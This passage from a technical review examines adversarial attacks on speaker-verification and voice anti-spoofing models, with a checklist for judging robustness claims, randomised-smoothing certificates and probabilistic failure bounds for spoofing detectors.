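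But 50 draws were too few. On 1,000 of the test recordings, accuracy kept falling until the attacker averaged about 275 draws per step, and it fell further with smaller steps, levelling off at 60.62%. Adversarial training alone scored 47.0% under its own best-tuned attack, so the lead was 13.62 points, down from almost 32 in the table.

The combined defence also increases the number of gradient computations the attack needs from 100 to 27,500. This is a limited obstacle for a network this small, because at ten milliseconds each, the computations would take under five minutes.

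The remaining gain is probably real, but a better training schedule might produce a gain as large. Pal and colleagues' PGD-10 network kept 75.6% accuracy without any transformation, though the attack used larger steps. Chen and colleagues expected their findings to hold for verification too but did not test this.

### A checklist for robustness results

Failures of testing tend to leave visible signs in the published numbers.

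| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole system, including the defence | The error jumps, as with plain noise (3.80% to 41.60%) |
| Compare the adaptive attack with the ordinary one | The adaptive attack does no more damage, so its gradient is probably wrong |
| Average over more random draws | Accuracy is still falling at the largest number tried |
| Use more and smaller steps | Accuracy is still falling at the end, or rises as the attack gets longer |
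| Restart from several random points | The best of several runs does far more damage than one run |
| Change the norm or the attack | One attack breaks a defence that holds against the others |
| Try transferred and score-based attacks | They do more damage than the white-box attack |
| Raise the budget until the defence fails | Accuracy stays high even when the perturbation drowns out the speech |

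How well quantisation protects Res-TSSDNet depends on the attack. With quantisation, the model's EER was 12.71% under one version of PGD but 54.29% under Carlini-Wagner, worse than with no defence.

Restarts matter because an attacker needs only one success. If a single run succeeds on a recording 20% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of five runs will succeed 67% of the time. Randomised defences give the attacker a similar advantage at login. If the system accepts a given altered recording 10% of the time, and the defence draws new noise on each attempt, submitting the recording five times raises the chance of getting in to 41%.

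### Which recent defences faced an informed attacker

An adversarially trained model has no separate defence component that an attacker could overlook, so any white-box attack on the model is already adaptive. Such a test should therefore be judged by how hard the attacker tried.

| Defence | Did the attacker target it? | Main limit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| F-SAT (2025) | Yes | At most five steps and a very small budget |
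| Mel-BAP (2026) | Yes, including below the trained band | Number of steps not reported |
| Alavi's worst-case filters (2026) | Yes, with new filters for each detector | The attack had not fully converged |
| PnP as a purifier (2026) | Yes | One attack algorithm and one verifier |
| PnP as a detector (2026) | No | – |
| Varying-strength diffusion (2026) | Yes, for two of three detectors | 20 steps, eight draws and one norm |

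The PnP paper also quotes a detection rate of 94.10% for MDD, the diffusion-based detector from 2025, again for an attack on the verifier alone. In all of these tests, the altered recording had to get past only one model, either a verifier or a spoofing detector. An attacker facing a purified cascade would need a recording that still gets past both models after purification, and none of these experiments measures how much harder that is.

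## Certified and statistical guarantees

Adversarial training cannot prove that a model is safe from every perturbation within the budget. PGD may fail to find a recording that the model misclassifies even when one exists, as adaptive attacks on several defences have shown. A certificate is a proof that, for a particular recording, no perturbation up to a stated size changes the model's decision. Randomised smoothing is the usual way to get a certificate for large networks.

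### The radius of a smoothed model

A smoothed model classifies a recording in three steps.

1. Make thousands of copies of the recording, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample of each copy.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the recording moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much, however erratic the network is. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the worst case in 2019. An answer that had a share $p$ of the votes keeps at least

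$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. Starting from 99%, a perturbation of size $\sigma$ leaves at least 91% of the votes, and one of size $2\sigma$ at least 63%. If the two most common answers have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the majority cannot change for any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

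$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

With smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ and two classes that split the votes 99 to 1, the certified $\ell_2$ radius $R$ is about 0.023. Changing every sample of a four-second recording at 16 kHz by 0.002 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.002 \times \sqrt{64{,}000} = 0.51$, about 22 times $R$. A perturbation of norm $R$ spread evenly over the same recording would change each sample by about three steps of 16-bit audio.

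A larger radius requires louder noise, because the number of copies limits how close to 1 $p_1$ can be shown to be. If all 10,000 copies agree, $p_1$ is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of $3.2\sigma$. A radius of 0.51 would then require a $\sigma$ of 0.16. For speech with a power of 0.004, that noise is about six times as powerful as the speech, and a spoofing detector would have to find faint synthesis artefacts beneath it.

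### A speaker network that tolerates loud noise

Speaker networks can tolerate noise this loud, at least on a small task. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned their 40-speaker LibriSpeech network with Gaussian noise of up to $\sigma = 0.3$, as well as ordinary noise and echoes. At test time they classified a single noisy copy of each recording, because using more did not improve accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy under the same iterated attack they used to test adversarial training.

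| Fine-tuned with Gaussian noise | Test noise σ | Unaltered | Iterated, ε = 0.001 | Iterated, ε = 0.01 | Iterated, ε = 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 100.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No | 0.01 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| No | 0.1 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 90.3 | 2.5 | 83.4 |
| No | 0.2 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 9.5 | 87.3 |
| Yes | 0 | 99.4 | 17.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
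| Yes | 0.2 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 |
| Yes | 0.4 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 44.8 | 93.1 |

The noise had to be about ten times the perturbation budget to stop the iterated attack. Fine-tuning alone did little, so most of the protection came from adding noise at test time. PGD training with randomly drawn budgets did much worse than smoothing, scoring 39.4% under the attack at ε = 0.01 and only 75.5% on unaltered speech. The comparison may overstate smoothing's advantage, given Chen and colleagues' objection to the attacks.

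Joshi and colleagues computed no certificates. At $\sigma = 0.2$, a four-second recording with 10,000 unanimous votes would have a certified radius of 0.64, which is enough to cover ε = 0.002 but not ε = 0.01, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.5. A useful certificate therefore looks feasible for this task, though it would require 10,000 passes through the network per recording.

Smoothing can also be combined with adversarial training. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues did this for image classifiers by attacking the smoothed model during training, and they obtained larger certified radii.

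### Certificates for embeddings and enrolled speakers

Counting votes works when the network chooses from a fixed list of speakers. A login system enrols new customers after training, so Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, smooth the embedding instead. They average the embeddings of each speaker's enrolment recordings into a centroid $c_k$ of length 1. For a test recording $x$, they average the embeddings of many noisy copies into $g(x)$ and choose the nearest centroid. If $c_1$ is the nearest and $c_2$ the second nearest, the radius is

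$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi), \qquad \varphi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g(x)\cdot(c_1-c_2)}{2\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2}.$$

Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ are at right angles, and $g(x)$ has an inner product of 0.8 with $c_1$ and 0.1 with $c_2$. Then $\varphi$ is 0.75, and the radius at $\sigma = 0.01$ is 0.0067. Even a perfect match with $c_1$ would give a radius of only 0.0105, while 10,000 unanimous votes would give 0.032. Korzh and colleagues likewise found larger radii when they smoothed class probabilities, but this approach requires a classifier for the enrolled speakers.

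On three-second VoxCeleb recordings with 1,118 enrolled speakers, smoothing at $\sigma = 0.01$ raised the EER of the ECAPA-TDNN network from 0.34% to 0.89% and that of the Pyannote network from 1.17% to 1.40%. Certifying one recording took about two minutes with ECAPA-TDNN and 30 seconds with Pyannote.

Korzh and colleagues plot certified accuracy at this noise level for radii of a few thousandths. A perturbation of size 0.004, spread evenly over three seconds, would change each sample by less than one step of 16-bit audio. In practice, PGD needed perturbations far larger than the certified radii to fool either the original or the smoothed model, though they caution that stronger attacks might narrow this gap.

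Another weakness of the published guarantee is that its statistical part uses a separate confidence interval for each enrolled speaker, and all the intervals must hold at once. By the paper's formula, the chance of an error is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$ for $K$ speakers, which is 67% with the default $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,118 speakers. The real error rate is probably much lower, and a stricter $\alpha$ would fix the problem but make the intervals about 40% wider.

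The other weak point is that the second-nearest centroid is not always the easiest one for an attacker to reach. Suppose three centroids lie at 0°, 60° and 180° on a circle, and the average embedding is $(0.15, -0.25)$. The formula gives a radius of $0.37\sigma$, but for some networks a perturbation of $0.20\sigma$ is enough to switch the answer to the third speaker. Taking the smallest $\varphi$ over all the other speakers would fix this.

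Korzh and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply to verification. The same averaging argument does give a bound for that case, however. Let $s$ be the average cosine between the noisy copies' embeddings and the enrolled one, and let $\theta$ be the threshold. An impostor cannot raise $s$ to $\theta$ with a perturbation smaller than

$$\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)\right].$$

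For $\sigma = 0.01$, $s = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.53$, this is 0.006. The verifier would have to use the averaged score for every login.

Any such certificate covers only small changes to one recording. It does not cover other recordings of the same speaker or protect against voice clones, because a clone is a new recording.

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) computed smoothing certificates in a speaker-classification case study. First classifying recordings by the speaker's gender roughly doubled the certificates. Korzh and colleagues, writing later, knew of no earlier provable guarantees for speaker recognition.

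### Noise on the waveform or on the features

A certificate covers perturbations only in the space where the noise was added. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares noise added to the waveform with noise added to the log-mel spectrogram, using classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds rather than speakers. At $\sigma = 0.02$, 68.42% of environmental sounds were classified correctly with a certified radius above zero when the noise was added to the spectrogram, and 65.53% when it was added to the waveform. The spectrogram-based model isn't necessarily more robust, because its certificates cover a different kind of perturbation.

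The feature radius at that noise level is 0.064 when the votes are unanimous. Doubling the power in a single time-frequency bin raises its natural-log value by 0.69, more than ten times the radius. An attacker can do that in a nearly silent stretch with a tiny change to the waveform, so the feature certificate would not cover some perturbations that a waveform certificate would.

The signal-to-noise ratio that a radius corresponds to also depends on the clip's loudness and length. At $\sigma = 0.0025$, the median waveform radius was 0.007996 for both datasets. This is the value that 10,000 unanimous votes give, so it reflects the number of copies more than the robustness of either model. The same radius corresponded to a signal-to-noise ratio of 84 dB for the keywords and 91 dB for the environmental sounds. The 7 dB difference comes from clip length, since Park and colleagues scaled every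 clip to the same average power and the environmental sounds were five times as long.

Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the share of keywords with a certificate from 92.25% to 80.05%. The proof still holds, but it applies to the classifier and the clipping together. The size of the drop is partly due to the scale of the waveforms. The published radii and signal-to-noise ratios imply an average power of 1, so clipping would have cut off many peaks even without noise. Recordings that already fit within the range would lose much less.

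### Sampling the failures of a spoofing detector

An $\ell_2$ radius does not usefully cover echoes, filters or new speech synthesisers, which change a recording by far more. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, estimate how often such changes make a detector fail. For one recording and one type of change, they draw the settings at random, for example a low-pass cut-off between 2.5 and 3 kHz, and record the probability $Z$ that the detector gives the correct label. The detector fails when $Z < \frac{1}{2}$. For any negative $t$,

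$$P\left(Z < \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \leq \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(Z-1/2)}\right],$$

because the exponential is above 1 whenever the detector fails and above 0 otherwise. This bound can be loose. If $Z$ is 0.9 on 99% of copies and 0.3 on the rest, the best choice of $t$ gives a bound of about 9%, although the true failure rate is 1%.

The average on the right also has to be estimated. The method splits the draws into $k$ batches of $n$, takes the largest batch average and divides it by a safety factor $d$, such as 0.9. The chance that the result is still too low is at most

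$$\left(1 + \frac{n(1-d)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-k},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ divided by its mean. With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 20$ and $d = 0.9$, this is negligible for $c = 1$ but 0.12% for $c = 5$. Erratic scores therefore need many more draws.

Kushnir and colleagues tested a detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST on 300 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. They aimed for an error probability of one in a million. The table shows how many recordings met that target with a bound below 1%.

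| Change | Range | Recordings with a bound below 1% | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Cut-off 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| Volume | −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% | 0.8% |
| Volume | −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% | 3.7% |
| High-pass filter | Cut-off 0.5–1 kHz | 87.3% | 10.7% |
| Speed | 0.75–1.35 times | 84.0% | 3.7% |
| Pitch | Up to 6 semitones either way | 61.3% | 34.9% |
| Background noise | 15–30 dB below the speech | 38.7% | 9.4% |
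| Room echoes | Recorded rooms | 8.7% | 25.2% |

A low percentage of certified recordings can result from too few draws rather than a weak detector. The average error probability was far above the target for background noise, with 6,000 draws per recording, and for room echoes, with 20,000, so more draws might have certified more recordings. For pitch, the error probability was tiny, so the high bounds are better evidence of a real weakness.

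The smallest bounds need more caution because they depend on an approximation for $c$ that can miss rare failures. For the low-pass filter, 97.7% of recordings had a reported bound below 0.001%, based on 20,000 draws each. If a detector gives $Z = 0$ on one copy in 10,000 and $Z = 1$ on all the others, there is a 13.5% chance that 20,000 draws contain no failure. In that case, the estimate of $c$ is zero and the method reports a bound near zero. Without further assumptions, 20,000 draws with no failure support a bound no lower than about 0.07% at this confidence level.

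The same method applies to a speech synthesiser if the random draws are texts and voices. The next table gives the upper bound on the share of each synthesiser's output that the detector accepts as live. Kushnir and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on a tenth of the generated recordings and computed the bounds from the rest.

| Synthesiser | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
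| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| F5 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |

The rows are hard to compare because the safety factor varied from 0.5 to 0.9, and a factor of 0.5 doubles the estimate. After fine-tuning, only the F5 result met the one-in-a-million target, while the error probability for ElevenLabs was about 0.4%. Each bound applies to one synthesiser, so a developer needs samples from a new synthesiser to compute its bound.

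### Random failures and worst cases

Randomised smoothing also relies on random draws, yet its guarantee covers the worst case because the smoothed model adds the noise itself at every decision, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. In the tests by Kushnir and colleagues, the random settings stand in for the attacker's choice, and a real attacker does not choose at random. If a detector fails on 0.1% of settings, a 1% bound on its failure rate over random settings is correct. But an attacker who tries 1,000 random settings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and a search guided by the detector's scores could need far fewer tries.

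Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, ran such a search against the detector of their own company, Resemble AI. Their program applied about 110 variants of ordinary changes to eight recordings, kept the ones that moved the score most, and extended them into chains of two or three. It discarded chains that made the words hard to recognise or changed the voice too much, leaving 4,847 of 17,405 chains. Artificial reverberation followed by the Opus codec moved one live recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to reverse the verdict. In another chain, automatic volume control moved the score by only 0.13, but MP3 compression then added 0.51.

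The 100 largest shifts all occurred on live speech, which the detector then scored as fake. In a login system, such failures would lock out customers rather than admit impostors. Müller and colleagues do not report how often random chains reverse the detector's decision, so the experiment does not measure how much the search improves on chance.
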